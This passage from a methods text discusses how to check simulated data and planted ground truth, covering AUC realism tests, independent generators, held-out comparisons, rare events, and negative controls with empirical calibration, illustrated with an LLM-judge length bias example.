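Amaranath and colleagues start with many possible values for the treatment effect and for hidden influences on the outcome, and favour those that produce data close to the real data. To check the result, they train a classifier to distinguish generated records from real ones and measure its *AUC*, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On one artificial data set, the method lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.62 with a flexible generator, and to 0.53 with a generator of the same form as the process that made the data. On three real data sets, the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.015, from starting values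 between 0.77 and 0.97. Choosing the best setting will not help much if the generator can't produce realistic data at any setting.

### Independent generators

A second generator with different assumptions can reveal a mistake that the first one does not. Amaranath and colleagues compared four neural generators on the job-training data. When all four used the effect estimated from the real data, the classifier's AUC ranged from 0.67 to 1.0. The same estimators also had different biases on data from different generators, so a researcher who had used only one would not have known how much the results depended on the choice of generator.

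Independence has to extend to the assumptions that matter for the method. Two teams that each fitted a straight line to the judge's scores would both record 0.58 as the truth, even if their programs were very different. Amaranath and colleagues also point out that an estimator with the same architecture as the generator may recover the simulated answer exactly, so the test would be an inverse crime even if different people had written the two programs. For model organisms, a second team could plant the same behaviour with another recipe and another base model, but both versions would still be planted and could share features that an unplanted behaviour lacks.

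### Held-out checks of realism

Researchers can also compare simulated data with real data held out from fitting, but a general comparison may miss the feature that matters. In the straight-line example, scores average 0.58 overall in both the real and the simulated data. But among answers of nearly average length, the real scores average 0.50 and the simulated ones 0.58. Comparing scores among these answers directly checks the quantity the analyst wants. With a standard deviation of 1, about 600 real answers of nearly average length would put the difference at two standard errors.

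A rare event is harder to check. A held-out sample of 1,000 records has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example of a one-in-1,000 event. If a simulator leaves such an event out, even the best possible classifier would have an AUC of only 0.5005, which is indistinguishable from guessing without an enormous number of records. The researcher would have to suspect the omission beforehand and look for that event specifically.

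Comparing a simulator's output with real data can't confirm the simulator's planted ground truth if the data don't reveal that truth. For example, a language model's activations don't come with a list of its features, so two simulators could produce equally realistic activations from different planted directions. A sparse autoencoder could then do well on one simulator and badly on the other, and comparing both with real activations wouldn't show which result to believe.

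### Real data with a known zero

Some real data contain a comparison in which the true difference must be zero, so that comparison doesn't need a simulator. Epidemiologists call such a comparison a *negative control*. For example, when researchers compared the side effects of two blood thinners, they also estimated the drugs' effect on ingrown nails. Neither drug should affect nails, so any difference suggested a bias in the data or the analysis.

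*Empirical calibration* uses several such controls to estimate how far a study's results tend to be from the true effect and how much that error varies, then shifts and widens the study's confidence intervals. It can also use artificial outcomes with a known nonzero effect. Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego tested this in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (2021), using simulated studies of 50,000 people with five negative controls each. In one scenario, a hidden factor affected both the treatment and the outcome, and the 95 per cent intervals contained the true effect only 31 per cent of the time.

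| Negative controls | Coverage before | Coverage after | Average interval width before | Average interval width after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden factor affects them as it affects the outcome | 31% | 79% | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Hidden factor affects them with varying strength | 31% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Hidden factor does not affect them | 31% | 36% | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Most of the benefit therefore depends on controls that share the cause of the bias, though unsuitable controls still helped slightly. The better coverage also came with intervals four to five times as wide. In another scenario, where the analysis left out an interaction between two patient characteristics, calibration lowered coverage from 96 to 87 per cent even though the interaction affected the controls in the same way as the outcome.

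The analyst in the judge example could use a negative control if the answers contained code. Hidden tests would show whether each program works, and making a program longer does not by itself make it work. If the analyst replaced the judge's score with the test result, the regression's weight on length should be zero. But the human ratings are as noisy as before, so the regression would still attribute some of quality's effect to length and return a positive weight. The analyst could then see that the same error affects the regression on the judge's scores.

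The day of the week on which each user asked a question would be a poor control. The day has nothing to do with quality, so the regression would give length a weight of about zero, and the analysis would look sound even if it weren't. Length has no true effect on either control, so the analyst can tell which one is suitable only by knowing where the error comes from.
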